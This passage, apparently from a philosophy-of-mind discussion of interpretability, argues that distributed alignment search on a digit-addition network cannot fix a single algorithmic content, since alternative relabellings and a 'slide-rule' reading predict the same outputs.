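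Both limits make it harder for an algorithm to fit by accident, but neither narrows the candidates to a single content. At stage 1 of the addition network, the digits and the sum both pass with a simple rotation on every pair of digits. So do relabellings such as 18 minus the sum, because distributed alignment search compares only the outputs of the network and the algorithm. Egan would call the choice between them a gloss. Someone who disagrees could require the algorithm to add the digits rather than compute an equivalent function. But an intervention can't check that either, because the slide-rule reading, on which the same network multiplies powers of ten, predicts the same outputs.
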